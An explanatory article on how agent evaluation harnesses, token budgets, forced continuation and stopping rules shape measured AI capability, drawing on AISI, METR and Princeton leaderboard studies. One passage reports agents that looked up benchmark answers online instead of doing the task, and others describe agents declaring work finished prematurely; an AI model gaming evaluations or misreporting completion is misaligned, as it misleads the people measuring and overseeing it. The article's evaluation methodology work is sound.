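# How evaluation harnesses change the measured capability of AI agents: forced continuation, token budgets and early completion claims

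## How an agent evaluation runs, and the ways a run can end

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a file editor. The model itself only produces text, so a separate program, the harness (or scaffold), sends it instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the results, sets the limits and determines when the attempt ends. An agent evaluation runs the model and harness together on a set of tasks and counts how many they complete. AI companies publish these counts when they release models, and government testers use them to estimate what an attacker could do with a model.

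The count describes the model and the harness together. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a model paired with a harness. In the survey's account, the harness presents observations, chooses what goes into each prompt, runs the loop, executes actions, stores state, and verifies and governs the work. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, also treats the pair as the thing under test. It distinguishes the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which runs tasks in bulk and grades the results. Either program can contain limits and stopping rules, and "harness" without an adjective covers both.

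### One coding task, from prompt to grade

In an example task from Anthropic, an agent has to fix a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. An attempt might go like this.

The harness starts an isolated computer that holds the faulty code. It sends the model a prompt with the task description and a list of tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. The model's reply contains a tool call, a structured request to use one of these tools, in this case to read the login code. The harness executes the call, adds the file's contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. *Setting Limits*, a page in the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, defines each reply from the model as one turn. On the next turn the model edits the code. It then runs the tests, one of them fails, and it edits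 the code again. The whole sequence, from the first prompt to the end, is called a run, or trajectory.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the most tokens a model can handle in one call, and the conversation has to fit inside it. Because the harness sends the history again on every turn, the total number of input tokens grows faster than the conversation. In an invented example, each turn adds 2,000 tokens, and the model writes 500 of them. After 100 turns the conversation is 200,000 tokens long, which would fill the smallest context window among the models tested in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). By then the harness has sent about 10 million input tokens (2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million), while the model has written only 50,000 tokens.

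A token budget, the most tokens an agent may use in a run, is hard to interpret unless the evaluator specifies which tokens count. AISI's software counts all tokens by default, but evaluators can set it to count only output or a weighted mix, such as a tenth of the input plus all of the output. In an invented example, the same run would count as about 10 million tokens by default, 50,000 if only output counted, and about 1 million under that mix.

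When the tests pass, the agent submits its work to the grader by calling a special submit tool. The grader here is a pair of tests that check whether the login code rejects an empty password and a missing one. The result depends on the code, not on what the agent's last message claims about it. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the existing ones.

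### How a run ends and what it then scores

A run can end in other ways than a correct submission. The table lists the common endings and how a coding evaluation would usually score each one.

| Ending | What happens | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct submission | The agent submits and the grader accepts the work | Success |
| Wrong submission | The agent submits and the grader rejects the work | Failure, unless the harness allows another attempt |
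| Stop response | The agent replies without calling a tool | The grader scores the work as it stands |
| Token or turn cap | The run uses up its allowance | The grader scores the work as it stands, nearly always a failure |
| Time limit | The clock runs out | As for a token or turn cap |
| Context overflow | The conversation no longer fits the context window | The grader scores the work as it stands, unless the harness shortens the conversation and goes on |
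| Infrastructure error | A model provider's server, the isolated computer or the grading code breaks | No score; the evaluator repeats the run or leaves it out of the average |

*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) defines a "stop response" as any reply that calls no tool, such as one that declares the task complete or further progress infeasible. Under native stopping, a stop response ends the run. Forced continuation is any harness rule that keeps the run going after the agent tries to stop.

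According to AISI's *ReAct Agent*, Inspect's standard agent responds to a stop response by asking the model to proceed or submit if the submit tool is on, and by ending the run if it is off. The message keeps a run from ending when a model writes that it is about to call a tool and then doesn't call it, which sometimes happens. An explicit submission does end the run by default, because the standard agent gets only one attempt. An early completion claim (a statement that the work is finished when the task is unsolved, or when the agent could still improve the result within the budget) therefore ends the run if the model makes it through the submit tool.

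Other harnesses let the agent continue after submitting an answer. McFadyen and colleagues ran every task under two rules. In one condition, the harness reported whether each submission was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. In the other, the harness returned only "Your answer has been saved" after every submission, and the run continued until the budget ran out. To prevent loops, a separate model also ended any run with three or more consecutive submissions that amounted to the same answer. A wrong answer on turn 20 would end a run under Inspect's defaults, but the run would continue under either of these rules.

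AISI's software still grades a run that hits a limit, "albeit nearly always as 'incorrect'". This affects coding agents less than agents that must submit a written answer, because partly finished code may still pass the tests, while an unfinished run may leave no written answer to grade. Some harnesses warn the agent before it reaches the limit. The one in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports the budget used after every tenth of the allowance and tells the agent to finish when the budget is almost gone. If the agent still has not finished at the limit, the harness submits its latest output, which may not be its best. Some runs can also exceed their cap. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of chip-design benchmarks, describes a harness that checks tokens, time and tool calls only between steps, so one long model call can overshoot the budget before the next check stops the run.

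For time limits, AISI distinguishes clock time from working time, which excludes time spent waiting for a model connection or retrying a failed request. Under a clock-time limit, a run that would have succeeded can fail because the server is busy.

Unlike the other ways a run can end, an infrastructure error usually changes the denominator of the reported accuracy. AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example of four runs: one right answer, one wrong answer, one crash during scoring and one grader reply that the software could not read. The reported accuracy is 1/2, since only two runs have scores. If the crash had happened while the agent was still working, an evaluator could have chosen to grade the unfinished work, and the accuracy would have been 1/3 if that work was wrong. Evaluators can instead repeat the runs that hit errors, but AISI's *Handling Errors* points out that if a bug affects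 only certain kinds of task, those tasks get extra attempts.

Evaluators partly choose whether a run counts as an error or a failure. McFadyen and colleagues limited each model call to 90 minutes and repeated every run that hit the limit, so no such run counts against a model in their data. A benchmark that limited the whole run to 90 minutes would normally record a run that hit the limit as a failure.

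How a run ends is also a poor guide to how much of the task the agent did. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded separately whether a run ended normally with something to grade and what it scored. They ran the model Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a benchmark of multi-day workflows that gives partial credit. With the harness Codex CLI, all 400 runs ended normally, and the mean score was 12 out of 100. With DeepAgents, only 53% ended normally, but the mean score was 59, nearly a third of which came from runs that ended abnormally. Partial credit makes the gap easier to see than a pass-or-fail test would. An evaluator who discarded the abnormal runs, or who took a normal ending as a sign of competence, would have badly misread these results.

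### Budget, stopping point and success point

A run can fail at a given budget for at least two reasons. The budget may cut it off, or the agent may stop before reaching the limit. Evaluators can distinguish these cases using three quantities.

- T is the token count at which the run would succeed if it went on. For a run that would never succeed, T is infinite.
- U is the token count at which the agent stops by itself. If the agent stops because it has just succeeded, U equals T.
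- B is the token budget.

With native stopping, a run succeeds only if its success point T comes no later than both the agent's own stop U and the cap B. The native score is therefore P(T ≤ min(U, B)), where P is the share of runs. With forced continuation, the agent's stop no longer matters, so the score is P(T ≤ B). The loss to early stopping is the difference between the two scores, P(U < T ≤ B), which is the share of runs in which the agent stopped too early but would have succeeded within the budget. This loss is zero if the agent always works up to the cap.

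An evaluator who ends a failed run learns only that T lies beyond the point where the run ended. Statisticians call such data censored. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses a related idea, "token-censored" success rates, to estimate how long a task a model can handle.

In an invented example, eight of ten runs have success points at 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 million tokens, and the other two never succeed. The agent stops by itself at 5 million tokens in every run that has not succeeded by then.

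| Token budget (B) | Score with native stopping | Score with forced continuation | Loss to early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2/10 | 2/10 | 0 |
| 5 million | 4/10 | 4/10 | 0 |
| 10 million | 4/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| 25 million | 4/10 | 8/10 | 4/10 |
| 100 million | 4/10 | 8/10 | 4/10 |

A larger token budget alone does not raise the score of an agent that stops by itself. Raising the cap from 5 million tokens to 100 million leaves the native score at 4/10, and an evaluator who saw only the native scores might conclude that the model could not do better. Forced continuation does not raise the score either while the cap is below 5 million.

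In practice, agents sometimes stop with budget left. Kang and colleagues gave two models up to 2,000 turns per run on ExploitBench, where the task is to write working attacks on known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine. Under native stopping, 96.7% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 runs and 92.7% of MiMo-V2.6-Pro runs ended on a stop response before the budget ran out, so the cap rarely determined when a run stopped. These results cover two models on one hard benchmark, and the percentages may not carry over to other tasks.

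A capability curve, which plots score against the compute allowed, can also obscure early stopping. Evaluators often draw these curves from runs they already have. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to simulate a range of smaller budgets after the fact and count a task as failed at any budget within which the agent had not solved it. Evaluators must also choose what to plot beyond the point where a run ended. In *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), which tests agents that modify themselves, a run that finishes under budget keeps its final score up to the full budget. This convention is reasonable, but it produces the same flat line whether the agent had reached the limit of its ability or had simply stopped early.

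Whether stopping early is a fault depends on which runs the agent abandons. If the agent in the example had stopped only in the two hopeless runs, it would have lost no successes and saved many tokens. When it stops at 5 million tokens in all six unfinished runs, it uses 40 million tokens in total for four successes. Continuing to a cap of 25 million per run uses 106 million for eight successes, and 50 million of those tokens go to the two runs that never succeed. Raising the cap to 100 million adds no successes and brings the total to 256 million. AISI expects the same pattern in real evaluations: the cost per success falls at first as budgets grow, then rises once the extra tokens only prolong runs that will not succeed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* reports what may be a real case of such runs. One of its models regularly hit the token limit on Cybench,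 a cybersecurity benchmark, yet much larger budgets barely raised its success rate.

The formulas assume that continuation leaves T unchanged, but this can fail in several ways. The message that restarts the agent adds new text to the conversation and may send the work in a new direction. Long runs may need context compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary and can lose information. A harness that reveals whether a submission was correct gives the agent information it lacked in the original run. The budget may also have an effect, since a harness like the one in *Thinking Before Thinking* shows the model how much remains, and both T and U could then shift with B. Only experiments can check how far T moves. One test is to hold the budget fixed and vary the continuation message. If the score changes with the wording by more than chance would explain, T depends on the harness too.

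## Three views of what a capability score should measure

In the invented example above, the same agent scored 4/10 when the harness let it stop and 8/10 when the harness kept it going. Researchers disagree about which score is the model's capability, and much of the disagreement comes from what they want the score for. A government judging how dangerous a model is wants to know the most anyone could get it to do. Someone comparing two agent designs needs to know what resources each one used. A company that plans to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know whether it will stop at the right time, so 4/10 may be the more useful score.

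### What a model can do when well resourced

McFadyen and colleagues liken the usual agent evaluation to testing "a human expert under severe time pressure". The agent gets a modest token budget and one chance to submit, and the evaluator publishes one score. If the agent fails, a reader can't tell whether the task was too hard or the budget was too small. AISI concludes that if the capability curve is still rising where the evaluation stopped, the score is only a lower bound.

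A small token budget can make evaluators underestimate a model's capability, but not overestimate it. For safety decisions, underestimation is the dangerous error. AISI warns that restricted budgets can lead decision-makers to underestimate agents and can obscure the scale of the risks. An attacker doesn't have to keep to the evaluator's cap, which was 2.5 million tokens per task in AISI's earlier cyber tests. AISI also points out that as tokens get cheaper, more people may be able to afford abilities that cost too much to use today.

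McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to publish scores over a range of budgets. Scores at high budgets are evidence about well-funded actors, and scores at low budgets are evidence about misuse by people with little money. They also want evaluators to document the rules on resubmission, feedback and the division of compute, and to justify them by the purpose of the evaluation, the deployment setting or the kind of actor under consideration. They consider it realistic to tell an agent whether its answer is correct when something outside the model can check the work, as with running code or a formal proof, but less realistic for open-ended expert questions. To track progress over time, they recommend comparing models at matched budgets within a large range shared by all the models.

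A curve can rise for different reasons, so they ask evaluators to separate three kinds of gain. Reach is the share of tasks a model can solve at all, reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many tokens it needs to solve them. Their own analysis counts a task as within reach only if at least two independent runs solve it, so a single lucky success is not enough. AISI says it now reports reach and reliability against budget, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or too small a budget.

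AISI also wants to establish "minimum informative budgets", and its test for one is whether extra compute still extends the model's reach. McFadyen and colleagues use a related measure of whether a curve is still rising at the cap B:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the score in percent, and g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1. For example, if a score rises from 60% at 5 million tokens to 63% at 10 million, g is 3/0.301, or about 10, so the evaluation ended too early. For g to be below 1, the last doubling of the budget must add less than about 0.3 points.

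This check can mislead when agents are free to stop, because early stopping also flattens the curve. In the ten-run example with native stopping, g is already zero at a cap of 10 million tokens. Evaluators need to know why the runs ended before they interpret a flat curve as the model's limit.

Even a very large budget gives only a lower bound, because a better harness might get more out of the same model. Evaluators use the term elicitation for the work of bringing out a model's best performance. McFadyen and colleagues kept their methods deliberately simple and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, which it calls their time horizon. Starace (2026) notes in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that METR also treats its published estimates as reasonable lower bounds, and that it spent two to three engineer-weeks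 tuning harnesses for two models and did lighter work on the others. Compute is also expensive, as some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, which AISI calls a practical issue for many evaluators.

### What a model can do at a known cost

A generous budget can also raise a score without any improvement in the model or the agent's design, as Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). A language model's output is partly random, so each new attempt is another chance to succeed. If the agent can check its answers, for instance by running tests, it can keep trying until one passes. The paper cites earlier results for AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding competitions. Its accuracy rose from close to 0% without retries to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Kapoor and colleagues saw "seemingly no limit" to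 the amount of compute that could increase accuracy.

Allowing many attempts can hide differences between models, which worries people who compare them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p and the agent recognises a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 1,000 attempts, a model with p = 0.1% has a 63% chance of solving the task, and a model with p = 1% is almost certain to solve it. With 10,000 attempts, both score nearly 100%, although the second model is still ten times as likely to succeed on any given attempt.

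Kapoor and colleagues tested how far retrying could go on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Several published agents claimed high scores there through elaborate designs that debugged code, searched over alternative solutions or had the model reflect on its mistakes. The comparison set them against three simple strategies:

- Retrying calls the same model up to five times if its code fails the example tests that come with the problem.
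- Warming does the same but raises the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, from 0 to 0.5 along the way.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after each failure.

Warming was not significantly different in accuracy from the best of the elaborate agents. Two of those agents cost over 50% more than warming, and a third, LATS, cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that evaluators must control for cost even if they care only about finding better designs, because "scientifically meaningless methods such as retrying" can raise accuracy. HumanEval is easy by current standards, and the paper left open whether reflection and debugging help on harder tasks, but its argument about cost doesn't depend on the answer.

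The paper's remedy is to plot accuracy against cost and find the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on both. The frontier also includes random mixtures of agents. For example, if agent A scores 40% at $1 per task and agent B scores 60% at $5, choosing between them by coin toss for each task averages 50% at $3. A third agent that scores 45% at $3 is therefore not on the frontier.

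Buyers and researchers need different measures of cost. A company choosing a product needs current prices in dollars. Dollars are a poor measure for researchers who want to know why one model is better than another, because prices fall over time and large providers can offer lower ones. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that researchers control for compute instead. They also warn buyers against technical stand-ins for price. Mistral, for example, had advertised a model using a chart of "active parameters", the parameters a model uses to process each token. Two older models on the chart had similar numbers of active parameters, but one provider charged twice as much for one as for the other.

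Members of the same Princeton group then built a system for running evaluations this way. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, ICLR 2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. Such a system was needed because earlier work had tested four or more of these models with the same agent harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

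The leaderboard standardises the evaluation harness, which starts the runs, logs every model call and adds up tokens and dollars. Any agent harness with a small Python interface can plug into it. Most of the benchmarks have a specialised agent harness, and three of them also have results with a generalist one, so readers can compare harnesses as well as models. For each benchmark, the leaderboard draws the Pareto frontier twice, once in dollars and once in tokens, and the two frontiers can include different models. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of eight benchmarks but on the dollar frontier for only one, because its tokens were expensive. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, GPT-5 and o4-mini tied on accuracy at 30%, but o4-mini was about five times cheaper.

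The project also checks how agents got their scores. Its researchers used language models to search the logs and found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task. They also found that a harness supplied with a customer-service benchmark had included actual test examples in its prompt, and they dropped that harness's results.

Other evaluators apply a spending limit after a run has finished. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of attacking and defending security agents, argues that claims about budgets are most credible when they compare a completed run with the same run cut off at a lower budget. On its defensive benchmark, it caps spending on tokens and paid tools at $0.80, and a run that exceeds the cap gets no points. Using the same run keeps the model, task and random variation the same at every budget, but it assumes that the agent would have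 worked the same way if it had known about the smaller budget.

### What a model and its harness achieve together

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues against treating any of these numbers as a property of the model, because at each step the model receives only the part of the run that the harness puts into its prompt. The model has access to earlier steps only if the harness passes them on, and it can correct a mistake only if the harness returns evidence of it. The paper borrows terms from control engineering, describing the harness as the controller and the model as one component that it governs.

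The paper describes three ways people read the resulting score. They treat it as a property of the model when comparing results across publications, as a fact about the benchmark when following the field's progress, and as a property of the whole agent when choosing a system to deploy. According to the paper, only the last reading is well defined. Starace draws a similar conclusion and calls a score from a single harness a "scaffold-conditional estimate".

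The control argument establishes that a score needs both parts, but it can't establish which part matters more. Zhang, Xu and colleagues make a further, empirical claim about that. They write B(M, H) for the score of model M with harness H, and define two variances:

- HV(M) is the variance of the score when the harness changes and the model stays the same.
- MV(H) is the variance when the model changes and the harness stays the same.

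The paper's "Binding Constraint Thesis" is that HV is often at least as large as MV for long tasks and models of similar ability. An experiment that varied both the model and the harness and found that MV was larger on average would count against it. Restricting the thesis to similar models makes it easier to support, because MV is then small from the start. HV also depends on which harnesses an evaluator includes, and the paper concedes that the field has no standard way of choosing them.

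As a remedy, the paper proposes that every benchmark submission include a Harness Card, a list of settings under seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Token and step budgets go under execution, and retry rules under scheduling. The paper accepts two designs for comparing models. Evaluators can lock one harness for all models, or vary models and harnesses in a grid of at least two by two, with the same stopping rules throughout. Some people object that separating a model from its harness is artificial because nobody deploys a model without one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues agree about deployment, but reply that anyone who ranks models has already claimed to separate the two.

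When a test covers the agent as a whole, the agent's decision to stop is part of its performance. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) design a benchmark around this decision and ask, "can agents tell when the job is done?" A human normally decides whether an agent's work is ready to use. The paper argues that agents can't take on more responsibility until they can make that judgement themselves.

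The 26 engineering tasks include speeding up a database, designing an aircraft and reconstructing machine parts from drawings. None has a pass mark. The agent receives a working but mediocre solution and has between 4 and 18 hours to improve it. A separate program then scores the final version on cases that the agent could not see or query. The score is (r − b)/(c − b), limited to the range 0 to 1, where r is the raw result, b is the starting solution's result and c is an estimate of the best attainable result. An agent can nearly always improve its result slightly, so it has to weigh the likely gain against the resources required and the risk of making the result worse.

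Cole and colleagues contrast this with two common designs. If an agent can query the grader while it works, it can optimise directly for the grader and never has to judge its own work. If hidden tests pass or fail the final version, the result doesn't show whether the agent could have predicted it. Forced continuation would interfere more fundamentally, because the harness would make the decision that the benchmark exists to test. Cole and colleagues also treat the time limit as part of the task, because telling an agent that it had longer could change its score even when no run reached the limit. This is a problem for budgets that evaluators impose after the runs, as in *Beyond Success Rate*.

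### One group, several purposes

Few of these researchers hold only one of the views. OWE-Bench lets the agent decide when to stop, but it also runs all its models in the same harness, reports each one's token use and dollar cost, and plots scores over a range of time limits. McFadyen and colleagues raise budgets to find out what models can do, and in the same paper they call for matched budgets and treat the submission rules as part of the measurement.

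AISI also considers cost, and its guidance on setting budgets recommends finding the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid overspending. That budget can be very different from the one at which reach stops rising. In the ten-run example with forced continuation, the cost per success is lowest with a cap of 4 million tokens, where the runs use 34 million tokens in total for four successes, or 8.5 million each. The score stops rising only at a cap of 20 million, where the runs use 12 million tokens for each of eight successes. The lower cap is sensible for someone paying for solutions, but it would show only half of the successes the model can achieve.

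The Princeton group faced the same conflict with its own leaderboard for CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The group first ran Claude Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, the leaderboard's usual harness for the benchmark. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and it scored far higher. The leaderboard's entry for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, which used CORE-Agent, lists 42.22% at a cost of $168.99, while the entry for *Claude Code* lists 77.78% at $87.16. The maintainers also corrected some grading errors by hand, then announced on the *CORE-Bench Hard* page that they now considered the benchmark solved.

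*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* says that one motive for the leaderboard was to compare models head-to-head in the same environment. CORE-Agent made this possible by giving every model the same harness, but its score underestimated what Opus 4.5 could do by more than 35 points. Cost control would not have prevented the error, because the higher-scoring run also cost less.

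The Princeton researchers behind the leaderboard have since written *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) with a group that includes three AISI staff, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper with McFadyen. They still consider benchmarks important, and propose supplementing them with a few long, messy, real-world tasks that people assess by reading closely what the agent did. The aim is to give early warning of abilities that may soon become widespread, so a single well-supported success is informative even if it was expensive and cannot be used to rank agents.

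### Where the views conflict

If more spending hardly changes a model's score, advocates of large budgets and advocates of cost control will report nearly the same number. METR concludes in a 2026 note on metrics that a raw score is fine in that case, given a reasonable amount of spending, and that evaluators only need a measure that accounts for compute when the returns to spending are high. Much of the argument therefore depends on how large those returns are, which is an empirical question. AISI expects them to be largest where agents can check their own work. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard found that a higher reasoning setting left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons, which counts against a general rule that more thinking helps. This finding doesn't contradict AISI's view, because a reasoning setting is not a token budget for the whole run.

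As in the ten-run example, early stopping matters more when agents abandon promising runs than when they abandon hopeless ones. If agents often give up too soon, an evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could achieve has reason to keep the runs going, while one who wants to know whether the agent can work alone should count the abandoned runs as failures.

A continuation message may also do more than keep the agent working. Telling the agent that its answer is wrong gives it information it might not have in real use, and with enough attempts this amounts to the retries that Kapoor and colleagues criticised in 2024. However, someone attacking a computer system usually finds out whether the attack worked, so the feedback is realistic in that setting. Even a message without feedback can contain advice. McFadyen and colleagues withheld all information about correctness, but their prompt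 still invited the agent to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. It is hard to settle by definition alone whether such a prompt brings out an ability the model already had or supplies part of the solution.

The choice of harness might matter less if it raised or lowered all models equally, because rankings would then survive. In this invented example they don't:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Mean |
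|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Model B | 54% | 56% | 55% |

Model B scores higher with harness 1, model A scores higher with harness 2, and their average scores are equal. The variance across harnesses (HV) is 25 squared percentage points for model A and 1 for model B, an average of 13. The variance between models (MV) is 4 with either harness. By the measure of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the harness matters about three times as much as the model.

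However, that ratio can't show whether rankings change. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, splits the variation in scores into the effect of the model, the effect of the harness, their interaction and the differences between repeated runs. The interaction is the variation that arises when a harness suits some models better than others. In the example, it adds 4 to both the average HV and the average MV. *MedicalHarness* proves that, in balanced designs, only the separate effects of model and harness determine which average is larger. Evaluators who want to know whether rankings change have to count the reversals as well, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues also recommend.

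If model rankings reversed when the harness changed, evaluators would have to decide which comparison is fair. They can give every model the same harness, which may happen to suit one of them, or give each model the harness that suits it best. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compares these two policies. It measures the gain from the second policy on tasks that were not used to choose the harnesses. Otherwise, a harness could be chosen just because it fit the test questions.

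## How much larger token budgets raise scores

A larger token budget can add almost nothing to an agent's score or raise it by more than half. The gain depends on the tasks and on the budget used as the baseline. The broadest measurements come from McFadyen and colleagues, who ran one simple harness on several models and benchmarks with budgets well above the usual ones.

### The AISI experiment

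The main experiment tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted each of the 398 tasks ten times, five with feedback on whether its submissions were correct and five without, for a total of 23,880 runs.

The paper also uses data that AISI had already collected on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Ten models attempted a set of capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security puzzles, and five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. Each task again had five runs, and the agents always learned whether they had succeeded.

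| Benchmark | Tasks | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 86 jobs on a command line | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 changes to real software projects | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 12 expert-level mathematics problems | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert questions from many fields | 5 million |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 medical conversations | 10 million |
| Capture-the-flag | 71 security puzzles | 50 million |
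| The Last Ones | 1 network attack with 32 steps | 100 million |

The caps cover input, output and reasoning tokens. When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, so a run could continue far beyond the model's context window. An agent could submit up to 999 answers, although the check for repeated answers usually ended a run long before that. Agents could run commands and Python code on the first three benchmarks, but on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench their only tool was the one for submitting an answer.

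McFadyen and colleagues turn each run into a curve. For run i, s_i is the best score of any submission, and κ_i is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The curve is

S_i(t) = s_i · 1(κ_i ≤ t)

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. On a pass-or-fail task, a successful run is therefore a single step from 0 to 1, and κ_i is the success point T from the first section. A failed run stays at 0 throughout. The capability curve is the mean over all N runs:

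S(t) = (1/N) Σ S_i(t)

Suppose three of five runs succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 6 million tokens. The success rate is then 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% with 3 million and 60% with 10 million.

Since the formula takes the best submission, the curve cannot fall. An agent that finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one still gets full credit. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored the runs without feedback by their first or last submission, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where agents often reached a good answer and then made it worse. A user who receives only the final answer would see a lower solve rate than these curves suggest.

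### Gains beyond the usual budgets

To measure how much a large token budget raises scores, McFadyen and colleagues needed a normal budget to compare it with, but 42 of the 61 published sources they checked gave no token limit. For TerminalBench, which limits clock time, and SWE-Bench Pro, which limits turns, they estimated token equivalents from their own runs by counting how many tokens an agent had used when the published limit would have stopped it.

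| Benchmark | Usual budget | Cap | Mean gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

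When the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end. The last column is the gain divided by log₁₀(cap ÷ usual budget). Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale.

The paper doesn't define the ± figures beside its averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but they probably describe the spread across the six models. If so, some models gained much more than 12 points and others gained little. The FrontierMath set has only 12 tasks, so a single problem that goes from never solved to always solved adds 8.3 points to a model's score. The problems are public, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

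TerminalBench gains only 1.3 points between the usual budget and the cap, mostly because the cap is only 37% higher. Its gain per tenfold increase in tokens is close to FrontierMath's. All six models were also above the threshold of 1 on g, the measure of remaining growth, over the last doubling before the cap. An evaluator who looked only at the 1.3 points would have concluded that the budget was large enough.

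The starting point of 7.3 million tokens is also well above what most leaderboard runs can use. It corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, which only the longest TerminalBench tasks get, and the median limit is 15 minutes. The real gap between leaderboard scores and high-budget scores is therefore probably larger than 1.3 points.

AISI's blog post reports that a larger budget raised performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, while the paper finds gains of about one point and a third of a point on the same benchmarks. The results differ because the blog post measures the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens, whereas the paper starts at 7.3 million and 16 million, after most of the rise has happened.

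The 25% also seems to be a relative increase. The blog post reports a rise of about 22% for Humanity's Last Exam with budgets up to 5 million tokens. That can't be percentage points, because the average gain over the full range, starting at 64,000 tokens, was only 11.9 points, or 15.5 with feedback. The two software benchmarks averaged about 66% at their caps, so a 25% relative increase means they rose about 13 points, from about 53%. That is still a big difference, and many publications don't report the token budget they used.

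### Cybersecurity tasks

Results on capture-the-flag tasks were the first clear sign that the usual caps had become too small. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each tested models from before and during November 2025 on a selection of private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Success rates rose for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more from the extra budget. AISI concluded that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical settings allowed.

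About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens before any run solved them. In a suite of 71 tasks, the size McFadyen and colleagues used, that would be about six tasks. Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities care most about hard tasks like these. AISI says its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. It also couldn't separate the harness's contribution from the model's, although comparing models in the same type of harness suggests that the model matters.

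AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the score (log-linear growth). In its illustration, a model scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or a little over 5 points per doubling. At the same rate, another 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens, or 1.25 billion per run.

At 50 million tokens, individual runs weren't very expensive. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while Irregular's ranged from under $1 on easier tasks to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. The total cost rises because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each.

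Scores also rise with the token budget on The Last Ones, a single long task. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 at different budgets. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved scores by up to 59%, and the curves showed no plateau. The operator needed only money for more tokens, not special skill.

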